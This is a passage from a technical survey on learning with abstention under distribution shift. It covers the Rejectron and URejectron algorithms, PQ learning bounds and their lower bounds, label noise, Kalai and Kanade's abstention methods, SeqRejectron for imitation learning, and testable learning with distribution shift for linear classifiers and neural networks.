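With this value of Λ, a single disagreement with h on the training data lowers a classifier's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than it could gain by disagreeing with h on the whole test set. Its score would then be negative, while h always scores 0, so each c_t agrees with h on every training input. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs from S, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

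Rejectron is a looser form of Rivest and Sloan's unanimity rule. It ignores disagreements that affect no more than a fraction ε of the test set, so it uses only a small number of dissenting classifiers. This allows a small error rate in exchange for a limit on false rejections.

For intervals, Rejectron works much like the counting rule. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, all labeled 0, and 1,000 test inputs. The adversary placed 300 of the test inputs in one gap and 200 in another, and the rest are clean. Let h output 0 everywhere and let ε be 0.05. In the first round, the best c outputs 1 on the part of the first gap that contains the 300 inputs. It cannot also cover the second gap, because the interval would then contain a training input labeled 0. Rejectron rejects the 300 inputs, and in the second round it rejects the 200 in the other gap. After that, no gap contains more than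 a few clean inputs, so the best score is below 0.05 and the algorithm stops.

Rejectron can catch test inputs that would be missed by a simpler method, which trains a classifier in H to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever looks like a test input. For linear classifiers in the plane, the simpler method can miss a dense cluster of test inputs between the positive and negative training examples, because no line separates the cluster from all the training data. Rejectron finds the cluster if some line that fits the training labels classifies it differently from h. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version, URejectron, that chooses S without labels.

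### Finding the dissenting classifier with one call to ERM

Searching all of H for the highest score might seem hard, but a single run of ERM on an artificial dataset is enough. The dataset contains Λ copies of each training input, labeled as h labels it. It also contains one copy of each test input still in S, with the opposite of the label that h gives it. A classifier makes few errors on this dataset if it agrees with h on the training inputs and disagrees with h on the test inputs. Its number of errors is exactly

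(number of test inputs still in S) − n·s_t(c),

so the classifier with the fewest errors is the one with the highest score.

For example, suppose n is 1,000 and 900 test inputs are still in S. The classifier h is wrong on all 900 reversed labels and has a score of 0. A second classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees on 150 of these test inputs makes 750 errors, for a score of 0.15. A third that disagrees with h on all 900 test inputs and on one training input makes 1,001 errors, because that training input appears 1,001 times. ERM would choose the second classifier.

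The learner stores h and the classifiers c_1, c_2 and so on, and labels a new input only if they all agree on it. It therefore never has to list S, which may be infinite.

Rejectron is only as fast as the ERM routine it calls, and ERM can be very slow for some classes. Researchers have therefore looked for PQ learners with a guaranteed polynomial running time, in work from *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) to *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) instead develops a statistical test for harmful changes in the input distribution, and names Rejectron as its primary motivation.

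### Proof of the guarantee

For the game against the white-box adversary, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the following. Let

ε* = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

and run Rejectron with ε = ε*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the clean test set, both the error and rej_z are at most ε*, whatever test set the adversary submits.

The error bound has a short proof. The classifier h and f both fit the training data perfectly, so they agree on every training input. The score of f in any round is therefore the share of test inputs that are still in S and that h gets wrong. Since f is in H, Rejectron stops only when this share, which is the error, is at most ε. This half of the guarantee holds with certainty, however the test inputs arose.

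The proof for false rejections relies on Rejectron never rejecting a training input. The training inputs and the clean test inputs come from the same distribution, so a set S that contains all the training inputs should contain nearly all the clean test inputs. But S depends on the adversary's test set, and the adversary has seen both samples, so the proof must cover every S that the algorithm could return.

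If the algorithm rejects inputs in T rounds, S depends on the T + 1 classifiers h, c_1, ..., c_T. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers in H can label the 2n training and clean test inputs in at most (2n)^d ways. The T + 1 classifiers can therefore produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns of accepted and rejected inputs.

Now take one fixed pattern that rejects r of the 2n inputs, and split the inputs at random into a training half and a test half. The pattern is a problem only if all r rejected inputs land in the test half. The first does so with probability 1/2, and each further one with probability at most 1/2, so the probability of this is at most 2^(−r). For the false rejection rate to exceed some value ρ, r must be greater than ρn. Adding up over all patterns, the probability that any of them causes a problem is at most

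(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−ρn).

This equals δ when ρ = (d(T + 1)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n. Since T is less than 1/ε, T + 1 is at most 2/ε, which gives

rej_z ≤ (2d·log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With ε = ε*, the right-hand side is at most ε*, which completes the proof. The adversary gains nothing from its knowledge because it can only influence which pattern occurs, and the bound covers all the patterns simultaneously.

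The square root comes from balancing the bounds on errors and false rejections. The algorithm may need up to 1/ε rounds to keep errors below ε. Each round adds another classifier to the description of S, so the bound on false rejections grows like d/(εn). The two bounds are equal when ε is about √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

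An adversary that adds correctly labeled examples to the training data does not weaken the guarantee. The extra examples rule out some classifiers in H but never f, and the original n examples can still be compared with the clean test set. The learner only has to make Λ larger than the new number of training examples.

### What the bound means in numbers

Take d = 10, δ = 0.01, and 100,000 examples each for training and testing. Then log₂(2n) is about 17.6, and

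ε* = √(20 × 17.6/100,000) + 6.6/100,000 ≈ 0.059.

The learner thus errs on at most 5.9% of the test set and falsely rejects at most 5.9%. Rejectron needs at most 16 rounds. An adversary that repeats a single mistake can succeed about 5,900 times, but if it submits more copies than that, the learner rejects them.

The proof replaces T + 1 with 2/ε, which is a loose upper bound. Keeping T + 1 gives a false rejection rate of at most 3.0% when there are at most 17 classifiers.

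Changing ε trades errors against false rejections. With the same data, limiting errors to 1% raises the theorem's limit on false rejections to 35%, while allowing 20% errors lowers it to 1.8%. Limiting both rates to 1% requires about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs.

Ordinary learning, where the test inputs also come from P and the learner answers all of them, requires far less data. The same counting argument limits the learner's error to 0.18% with 100,000 examples. The bound for arbitrary inputs is about 30 times larger at this sample size, and the ratio grows with n because that bound shrinks like 1/√n while the ordinary one shrinks like 1/n.

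Because the error rate is a share of the whole test set, it can look low when the adversary alters most of the inputs. If the learner rejects 85% of the inputs, an error rate of 5.9% means that about 40% of its answers are wrong. Montasser notes that the algorithm may abstain on every test example. A user who wants reliable answers therefore needs to check the rejection rate as well as the error bound.

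The bound also doesn't control how rejections are distributed across groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to classify a person's gender from a photograph. Commercial systems for this task were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. A selective classifier might reject dark-skinned faces much more often, which can itself be harmful. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

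### Guarantees for future inputs

The theorem for the white-box game covers only the test set that the learner has seen. In PQ learning, the same classifier must also work on future inputs from Q. For this case Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where now ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For the same d, n and δ, ε* is about 9.9%. The learner therefore makes errors on at most 19.9% of inputs from Q and rejects at most 9.9% of inputs from P. In the white-box game, both bounds are 5.9%.

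The bound is weaker because the proof needs an extra step. Rejectron chooses S to make the error low on the test inputs it has seen, so the error on new inputs from Q may be higher. The proof again counts all the sets S that the algorithm could return. It shows that, with high probability, none of them has an error of at most ε on the test sample but more than 2ε on Q. A similar argument extends the limit on rejections in the training sample to new inputs from P.

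### Sequences of decisions

Each decision that a robot or self-driving car makes affects its later inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to this case. The learner imitates an expert. It receives recordings of the states the expert encountered and the actions they took in a training environment, but only recordings of states from a test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands.

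Actions may have different effects in the test environment than in training, as when a self-driving car trained on dry roads drives on ice. The learner may stop at any point. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment its costs before it stops should be close to the expert's.

One could run Rejectron separately at each step, but the number of recordings required by this analysis would grow with the square of the number of steps. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, considers whole runs instead. It follows one policy that matches all the recorded expert actions, and stops at the first state where any of a small set of other matching policies, called validators, would act differently. Goel and colleagues proved that about 1/ρ validators, drawn at random in a suitable way, are enough to ensure that the learner stops too late in at most a share ρ of the recorded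 test runs on average, whichever matching policy is the expert's.

For a finite class of K deterministic policies and n recordings from each environment, the learner stops in training at a rate of order √(log K/n), up to logarithmic factors. The same bound applies to its extra cost in the test environment, as a share of the largest possible cost. This is the 2020 theorem's rate with log K in place of d, and it is also optimal up to logarithmic factors.

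Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with 30 labeled demonstrations in each. When a validator disagreed, the learner handed control to the expert. In one task, the learner had to swing up a pendulum that was made 40% heavier for the test. The method closed 99.8% of the performance gap between plain imitation and the expert, and handed over control in only 2.4% of training episodes. For a two-legged walker whose motors had only 40% of their normal torque, it closed 51% of the gap. When the only change was a single shove at the start of the walk, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those in the training data.

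These experiments support stopping at a disagreement more than they support the particular way of choosing validators. Choosing validators carefully clearly helped with the pendulum, but in the other four environments, choosing them at random from the same pool of policies worked about as well. The theorem does not cover the simplified version, which uses a pool of separately trained policies instead of all the policies that match the data.

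The method also requires recordings of an expert in the test environment, and these recordings may not exist before deployment. As with Rejectron, the guaranteed limit on how often the learner stops applies only under training conditions, so after a large change the learner may stop in nearly every episode.

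## What rejection costs: lower bounds, label noise and richer outputs

Ordinary learning achieves an error rate of d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do much better than Rejectron's √(d/n) when P and Q differ.

### Why errors and rejections cannot both fall faster

The proof uses a class in which each classifier outputs 1 on exactly d whole numbers and 0 elsewhere. P is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 8n, so n training examples cover at most an eighth of them. Q is uniform on a much shorter range, from 1 to k, and the d numbers labeled 1 all lie at random places in it.

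Take d = 10 and n = 100,000. P then covers 800,000 numbers, and the proof sets k to √(8dn), or about 2,830. The training data contain about 12% of the numbers in the short range, typically including one of the ten 1s. About 2,500 numbers remain unseen. Roughly nine of them have the label 1, and nothing sets these nine apart. The learner has three options for the unseen numbers:

- If it rejects them, it rejects 2,500 of the 800,000 numbers under P, or 0.31%.
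- If it answers 0, it is wrong on about nine of the 2,830 numbers under Q, which is also about 0.31%.
- If it answers 1, it is wrong on almost 90% of Q.

Rejecting some of the numbers and answering 0 on the others gives about the same total of errors and rejections as either choice alone. In general, the proof shows that this total is at least 0.088·√(d/n) on average. For the same d and n, with δ = 0.01, the upper bounds for PQ learning from the previous section add up to about 30%. The lower and upper bounds shrink at the same rate but differ by a large factor, so the actual size of the total remains uncertain.

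A learner that always answers 0 errs only on the ten numbers, out of 800,000, that have the label 1. The problem would be easy if the test inputs also came from P, but they come from Q, which makes those ten numbers about 280 times as likely. More test inputs would not help, because Q is the same whichever numbers have the label 1. Even a learner that knew P and Q exactly would not know which numbers those are.

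The distributions P and Q that give the lower bound change with n. For a fixed pair, the combined rate of errors and rejections may eventually fall faster as n grows. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a lower bound for fixed distributions as a possible improvement.

### The trade-off between errors and rejections

The same example explains the trade-off. For a range of length k, rejecting the unseen numbers gives a rejection rate of about k/(8n) on P, and answering 0 gives an error rate of about d/k. Shortening the range lowers the rejection rate but raises the error rate, and their product stays at about d/(8n). If a learner must keep its error rate below ε, a range of length d/(2ε) forces it to reject a large part of that range, which is on the order of d/(nε) of P.

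Rejectron achieves this trade-off up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, δ = 0.01, a million training examples and a million test examples, its bound on false rejections in the white-box game is 8.4% if the user allows 0.5% errors, and 0.84% if the user allows 5%.

The user has less choice for future inputs from Q. The PQ theorem requires ε to be at least about 3.4% here and guarantees only that the error is at most 2ε, so no setting guarantees an error below about 6.8%, however many rejections the user accepts.

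### The test set must be large too

The lower bound for PQ learning concerns only the number of training examples. For the white-box game with n training and m test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that errors plus rejections can be at least on the order of

√(d / min(m, n)).

To keep the sum below ε, both sets need on the order of d/ε² members.

The bound for small test sets relies on an adversary that repeats inputs. Suppose d = 10 and P is again uniform on 800,000 numbers, but the ten numbers with label 1 can be anywhere among them. The learner has 100,000 training examples and only 1,000 test inputs. The adversary picks 100 numbers from the clean test set that have label 0 and do not occur in the training data. It adds five unseen numbers with label 1. It then submits nine copies of each of these 105 numbers and fills the other 55 places with copies of one easy input.

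The learner receives 105 unfamiliar numbers, each nine times, and has no information about which five have the label 1. If it rejects them all, it rejects 100 of the 1,000 clean test inputs, or 10%. If it answers 0 for all of them, it makes 45 errors, or 4.5%, and if it answers 1, it makes 900, or 90%. A larger training set would not prevent this attack, because the construction uses a wider range of numbers as n grows.

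In PQ learning, the adversary cannot adapt its inputs to the clean test set. Goldwasser and colleagues did not determine how many test inputs this setting requires, but they thought a lower bound with a term of order 1/m was likely, which would allow much smaller test sets.

### Label noise

The results so far require the correct labeling rule to belong to H. Suppose instead that the best classifier in H has error at most η on both the training and test distributions. Ordinary agnostic learning, where the two distributions are the same, gets close to η with enough data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that when the distributions differ, errors plus rejections can be at least √(η/8), even with unlimited data.

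Their example uses classifiers that output 1 on exactly one number. Let η be 2%. In training, each number from 1 to 10 has probability 1%, an eleventh number has the remaining 90%, and every label is 0. At test time, the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely, and one of them, chosen at random, has label 1. The classifier that outputs 1 on that number has an error of 1% in training and none at test time.

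The learner can't tell from the training data which number it is. Rejecting all ten numbers gives a rejection rate of 10% on the training distribution, and answering 0 on all ten gives an error of 10% on the test distribution. In general, the construction has about √(2/η) such numbers, and the resulting rejection rate or error is about √(η/2).

Rejectron needs a smaller weight Λ in this setting. The best classifier f and the learner's classifier h may each be wrong on a share η of the training data, so they may disagree on up to 2η of it. With the usual Λ = n + 1, these disagreements would give f a negative score, and Rejectron could stop while h was still wrong on many test inputs. With a smaller Λ, it stops only when f and h disagree on at most ε + 2Λη of the test inputs, not counting those it has rejected.

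However, a smaller Λ also lets Rejectron reject more training inputs. In each round, the share of the test set it removes must be at least Λ times the share of the training set it removes. It can't remove more than the whole test set, so it rejects at most 1/Λ of the training inputs. A Λ of about 1/√η balances the two effects.

If the error of f is at most η in training and η′ at test time, then as the amount of data grows, the upper bounds on the algorithm's error and on its rejection rate on the training distribution approach 2√(2η) + 2η′ and 4√(2η), respectively. When η and η′ are both 0.1%, these limits are 9.1% and 17.9%. When both are 2%, the limits are 44% and 80%, which are too high to be of much use. The learner must also know η in advance to set Λ.

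Users can again trade errors against rejections. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives the sharpest known bound, for classes that polynomials of low degree approximate well under the training distribution. If the learner may reject a share ρ of training inputs, its error on the test distribution is at most

e_test + (e_train + e_best)/ρ + ε.

Here e_train and e_test are the training and test errors of the classifier in H with the lowest sum of the two, and e_best is the lowest training error in H. Halving ρ doubles the middle term. In the ten-number example, e_train is 1% and both e_test and e_best are 0, so at ρ = 5% the formula gives 20% plus ε. A learner that rejects five of the ten numbers and answers 0 on the others has an average error of 5%.

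The barrier depends on the kind of noise. In the example, the training label of one number is always wrong. Under Massart noise, the correct rule belongs to H, and each training label is wrong at random with probability at most η < 1/2. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the learner can then fit a classifier to a very large extra sample, use it to relabel n other training inputs, and run Rejectron on those. This restores the guarantee for noise-free labels, apart from a slightly larger logarithmic term.

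The extra sample needs on the order of dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²) examples, because the relabeling must be correct on all n inputs. For d = 10, η = 10% and δ = 0.05, cleaning 1,000 labels takes about six billion examples, ignoring constant factors.

### Choosing what to reject without labels

URejectron, the second algorithm in the 2020 paper, uses unlabeled training and test inputs to choose the accepted set S. In each round, it looks for two classifiers in H that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on as many accepted test inputs as possible. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the algorithm rejects every input on which they disagree and starts the next round; otherwise, it stops.

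In the white-box game, its bounds on errors and false rejections match Rejectron's. The bounds hold simultaneously for every labeling rule in H, so a user can choose S once and combine it with any classifier in H that fits the training labels. S can also be used with a separately trained classifier that has more than two labels, although the theorem covers only two.

URejectron needs a stronger form of ERM than Rejectron because it searches for a region where two classifiers disagree, rather than for a single classifier in H. For linear classifiers in the plane, such a region consists of two opposite wedges between two lines. To find the best region, URejectron labels all training inputs 0 and all accepted test inputs 1, counts each training input n + 1 times, and runs ERM over the class of all such regions. ERM over this class can be much harder than ERM over H.

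URejectron, which doesn't use the training labels, also rejects some inputs whose labels are certain. Suppose H consists of intervals and two neighboring training inputs both have the label 1. Every interval that fits the labels contains the gap between them, so Rejectron accepts any test input there. URejectron also considers two intervals that both give these training inputs the label 0, one of which covers part of the gap. If 300 of 1,000 test inputs lie in the gap, URejectron rejects all 300, although the training labels imply that their label is 1.

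### A fixed cost for each abstention

PQ learning counts rejections on P even when the test inputs come from Q. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's model to handle out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In this model, each abstention adds a fixed loss α and each wrong answer adds 1, and the learner's loss is the average over the test set. As in the 2020 theorem, the correct rule belongs to H and the learner sees the unlabeled test set.

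Their algorithm, Min-Max Abstention, first fits a classifier h to the training data. For any choice of test inputs to abstain on, it can compute the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that would result if any classifier consistent with the training data were the correct rule. It picks the choice that minimizes this worst-case loss. The choice may be probabilistic, such as abstaining on an input half the time. As with Rejectron, ERM on a dataset with reversed test labels finds the worst case, and a standard convex optimization method then adjusts the abstentions.

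For a white-box adversary, the loss is at most

α·(share of test inputs altered) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof compares the algorithm with a learner that knows which inputs the adversary altered and abstains on exactly those. That learner pays α for each altered input. On the clean inputs, two classifiers that both fit the training data rarely disagree, which gives the second term. Min-Max Abstention doesn't know which inputs were altered, but its worst case is the lowest of all possible choices, including this one.

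If d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, and the adversary alters 30% of the test set, the bound is 3% for the altered inputs plus 0.36%, or about 3.4%. In the same case, Rejectron's guarantees allow an error of 5.9% and a rejection rate of 35.9%, for a total loss of about 9.5%.

When the test inputs are independent draws from Q, the expected loss is at most

α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

If P and Q are equal, only the second term remains, and the learner achieves the fast rate of ordinary learning. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of √(d/n), because the learner's loss is measured only on the test set it receives. In the hard example, it can abstain on the short range when the test inputs come from Q, and clean inputs from P add nothing to its loss.

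Kalai and Kanade also showed that their result implies a PQ guarantee. They mix a share √(d/n) of inputs from Q into P and set α, the loss for each rejection, to about the same value. The expected loss on the mixture is then of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Errors on Q and rejections on P each have a weight of about √(d/n) in this loss, so dividing by that weight gives the familiar √(d/n) bound on both rates.

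As in the mushroom example, total variation can overstate the harm from a shift. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1/2, the distance is 1/2, but no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P. In this case, a refined version of the theorem drops the abstention term and doubles the other, which lowers the bound from 5.4% to 0.73% with the numbers above.

The result for Q bounds only the expected loss. If Q puts half its probability on an input that never occurs in training, the number of copies in the test set varies by about √n between draws. Kalai and Kanade proved that, in such a case, the loss of any learner exceeds α·TV(P, Q) by at least α/√n with constant probability.

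The method also extends to linear regression, where the learner predicts a number and its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average label for that input. Inputs and weights are vectors of length at most 1, and the average label must be a linear function of the input, though individual labels may be noisy. The expected loss is at most α·TV(P, Q) plus a term of order log n/√n. The algorithm runs in polynomial time without assuming an ERM routine, because finding the worst linear function reduces to a known problem that can be solved efficiently.

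### Agents that act at random or imitate an unfamiliar expert

SeqRejectron, which decides when an imitating agent should stop, has the same square-root rate as Rejectron if the policies are deterministic and include the expert's. Goel and colleagues also studied experts that choose their actions at random. Two random policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing, so the algorithm adds up their differences along the run. It measures each difference by the squared Hellinger distance,

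1 − Σ √(p(a)·q(a)),

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. The agent stops when its total distance from any validator exceeds a threshold θ. If the agent steers left with probability 0.5 and a validator with probability 0.6, the distance is about 0.005 per step, so with θ = 0.1 the agent stops at step 20. For deterministic policies, each distance is 0 or 1, and any θ below 1 makes the agent stop at the first disagreement.

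This case requires more labeled data. For a class of K policies, the algorithm needs on the order of log K/ε⁴ recordings labeled with actions and log K/ε² unlabeled ones to keep both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the test environment (again as a share of the largest possible cost) below ε. Goel and colleagues proved that every proper learner needs at least on the order of log K/ε³ labeled recordings, even if each run has only one step. At ε = 0.1, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

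In one variant, the expert takes over when the agent stops, and the cost covers the whole run. If the expert's random choices hardly affect its total cost, log K/ε³ labeled recordings are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which brings the upper bound close to the lower bound.

In the third case, the expert is deterministic but outside the class. Let Δ be the smallest share such that some policy in the class deviates from the expert in at most that share of runs in each environment. SeqRejectron then lets validators contradict some recorded actions, at a penalty, much as Rejectron uses a smaller Λ for noisy labels. The average stopping rate and extra cost are of order √Δ plus the usual terms that shrink with more data. If Δ is 1%, the first term is on the order of 10%. Goel and colleagues left efficient algorithms for both random policies and experts outside the class to future work.

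Their experiments with a simplified version support adding up small differences. In Space Invaders, where the policies were random, this rule closed 68% of the gap between plain imitation and the expert while stopping in 5% of training episodes. With the same validators, a rule that counted disagreements between the most likely actions closed only 4% of the gap.

The validators also had to be able to disagree with the agent in unfamiliar states. Validators trained to disagree on the test recordings produced the 51% result for the two-legged walker, while plain copies of the agent, trained on resampled data, closed only 16% of the gap. In an easy version of the game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state. The copies all learned that action, so they never disagreed and the agent never stopped.

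## From 2021: selective learning that runs in polynomial time

Rejectron finds each dissenting classifier with one call to ERM, but for many classes no fast algorithm for ERM is known. For example, linear programming quickly finds a linear classifier that fits all the labels if one exists, but if none does, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard when the inputs have many coordinates. Rejectron faces this harder problem even when every training label is correct, because it gives the test inputs reversed labels, and usually no classifier in H fits all the training labels and reversed labels together. Researchers first looked for a weaker routine to replace ERM, and later for training distributions that make the problem easier.

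### Replacing ERM with one-sided learning

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade replaced ERM with reliable agnostic learning, a 2012 model for applications where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The labels may be arbitrarily noisy. A positive reliable learner competes only with the classifiers in H that make no false positives (outputs of 1 on examples labeled 0). If the best of these has a false negative rate of opt, the learner must achieve a false negative rate of at most opt + ε and a false positive rate of at most ε. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels swapped, and a class is reliably learnable if it has both kinds of learner. Unlike Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner, these learners may make a few errors.

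Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier c on the data from P and splits the inputs into a slice that c labels 0 and a slice that c labels 1. In the first slice, c is wrong on any test input whose correct label is 1. The algorithm mixes the slice's training inputs, with their correct labels, and its test inputs, all labeled 1. A positive reliable learner then finds a classifier that outputs 1 on many of the test inputs but on almost none of the training inputs labeled 0. Slice-and-Dice rejects the region where this classifier outputs 1, then repeats the search on what is left. It stops when few test inputs remain or the new region contains less than a fraction ε/2 of them, which takes at most (2/ε)·ln(1/ε) rounds, or 46 for ε = 0.1. The other slice works the same way with a negative reliable learner.

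The proof again relies on the correct rule f belonging to H. On the mixed dataset, f makes no false positives, because it is right on the training inputs and no test input has the label 0. If f output 1 on a sizable share of the remaining test inputs, the learner would have to do nearly as well as f and would find a sizable region to reject. So when the learner finds no such region, c's answer of 0 must be right on nearly all of the remaining test inputs.

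The slicing is necessary. Suppose H consists of the linear classifiers in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test set also contains a second opposite pair, v and −v. The training labels don't determine the labels of v and −v, so the learner must reject both. But a line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no classifier in H can single out both v and −v. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and such a line can separate those two points.

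Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that a PQ learner (few errors on Q, few rejections on P) can be used to build a reliable learner. The PQ learner receives the examples labeled 0 as training data and the inputs labeled 1 as an unlabeled test set. The reliable learner's classifier then outputs 1 wherever the PQ learner outputs 1 or rejects. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, so no weaker routine can replace reliable learning in PQ learning.

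PQ learning thus seems to lie between ordinary realizable learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. Parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1, suggest that it is easier than agnostic learning. Learning parities from noisy labels is believed to be so hard that cryptographers base encryption on it, but PQ learning of parities takes only linear algebra. If the training data give 1100 the label 1 and 0110 the label 0, then 1010, their bitwise sum modulo 2, must have the label 1. The learner rejects every input that is not a sum of training inputs.

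PQ learning seems to be harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, which output 1 if all the bits in some set are 1, are easy to learn in the ordinary model, but a PQ learner for them would also give an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas (ORs of conjunctions), a problem Valiant posed in 1984. Each term of a DNF formula makes no false positives, and if the formula has s terms, at least one of them covers at least 1/s of the positive examples. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore do slightly better than guessing on DNF formulas, and boosting could turn it into an accurate learner.

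### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

These hardness results concern learners that must work for every training distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, assumed a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and left the test distribution arbitrary. They also let the learner refuse the test set as a whole. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled inputs from Q, and either refuses or accepts and outputs a classifier h. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

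- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h has an error of at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if P and Q are equal, the learner accepts.

With noisy labels, the error may also include a constant multiple of λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any classifier in H achieves. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

Testing whether P and Q are equal takes far too many samples, so the learner compares their moments, which are the averages of powers and products of the coordinates.

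Suppose that the inputs are one-dimensional, the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and the correct rule outputs 1 only above 4. A learner with 1,000 training examples has a 97% chance of seeing only 0s, in which case it outputs 0 everywhere. An adversary could then put the whole test set above 4, where every answer is wrong. But the average of x⁴ under the Gaussian is 3, and each input above 4 has an x⁴ of more than 256. If the average of x⁴ on the test set is also about 3, at most 3/256 of the inputs, or 1.2%, can be above 4. If the average of x⁸ is also close to its Gaussian value of 105, the limit falls to 0.16%. The learner can therefore certify a low error without test labels or knowing the threshold.

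For richer classes, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k. If these moments are the same for the test set and the training distribution, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution also nearly agree on the test set.

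The correct rule f is not a polynomial, so the proof sandwiches it between two polynomials, one never above f and one never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small under P, and it then stays small on the test set because the moments match. The two inequalities must hold at every input, since Q can put its probability anywhere.

With p coordinates, this method takes p^O(k) time. For 100 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 4 has 4.6 million coefficients, and one of degree 10 has about 47 trillion.

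For linear classifiers under a Gaussian, the degree would have to be about 1/ε², but Klivans and colleagues found a faster method for noise-free labels. If the training data contain enough of both labels, the learner estimates the boundary very accurately and checks that few test inputs fall where classifiers close to the estimate disagree. If nearly all the labels are the same, it uses moments of degree up to about log(1/ε), as in the example. The running time is p^O(log(1/ε)).

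TDS learning can still be much harder than ordinary learning. For monotone functions of p bits, ordinary learners need about 2^√p time, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in p.

### Tolerating a small shift

Completeness applies only when P and Q are identical, and moment matching can fail when they differ even slightly. In the Gaussian example, suppose the adversary moves one test input in a thousand to 100. The average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 100,000, and the learner rejects the whole test set, although answering everything would have raised its error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

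*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* replaces matching with the weaker requirement that the average square of every polynomial of degree at most k be at most a bounded factor larger on the accepted test inputs than under P. This is enough for the sandwiching argument, because a small gap multiplied by a bounded factor is still small.

If some polynomial violates the requirement, there must be a threshold above which its square occurs far more often in the test set than under P. The algorithm rejects all inputs above that threshold and searches again. In the example it finds x² and rejects the inputs at 100, along with a region that the Gaussian almost never reaches. A parameter α controls the trade-off. The bounded factor is 200/α, and the rejection rate on P is at most

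α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2.

This work gave the first PQ learners for linear classifiers, intersections of linear classifiers, and decision trees that avoid running time exponential in a power of p. For linear classifiers with noise-free labels and Gaussian training inputs, the learner runs in time p^O(log(1/ε)) and has both error on Q and rejection rate on P of at most ε. The noise-free results also hold in the white-box game.

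The same filter leads to tolerant TDS learning, where the learner must accept the test set whenever TV(P, Q) is at most a chosen tolerance θ. Any PQ learner can do this by measuring the share of test inputs it would reject and refusing the whole set if that share is clearly higher than its rejection rate on P plus θ. Otherwise it answers every input, and at worst it is wrong on all those it would have rejected. If the PQ learner's error and rejection rates are both 1%, θ is 5% and the measurement error is 1%, the total error is at most 8%.

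With noisy labels, this conversion has the same square-root barrier as PQ learning. Using the filter directly avoids this barrier and achieves an error of O(λ) + 2θ + ε. All these results require a training distribution with a known, simple form, such as a standard Gaussian or uniformly random bits, which few real datasets have.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to networks that output a number, with root mean squared error as the loss. If the learner accepts, its test loss is at most the lowest training loss of any network in the class, plus the lowest sum of training and test loss for any single network in the class, plus ε.

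Their assumptions about the training inputs are milder than before. In one setting, the inputs are bounded and low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average. In the other, the inputs may be unbounded, but large values must be rare enough in every direction. These conditions suffice because such a network's output changes gradually with its input, whereas a classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1. A single polynomial can therefore approximate the network at every point of a ball. For unbounded inputs, moment matching certifies that test inputs outside the ball contribute little error.

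The learner avoids expanding huge polynomials by using a kernel, a formula that directly gives the inner product of two expanded inputs. The learner builds a compact set of features from both training and test examples, then checks on fresh data that no combination of these features has a much larger average square on test examples than on training examples.

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs and weights, the running time is polynomial in p, 1/ε and the bound on the labels. For a single ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, the time grows like 2^O(1/ε). For bounded inputs, these times match the best known for learning without shift. The learner has to accept only when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, so these results are not tolerant. They also require some bound on the test labels, which Chandrasekaran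 and colleagues proved is necessary.

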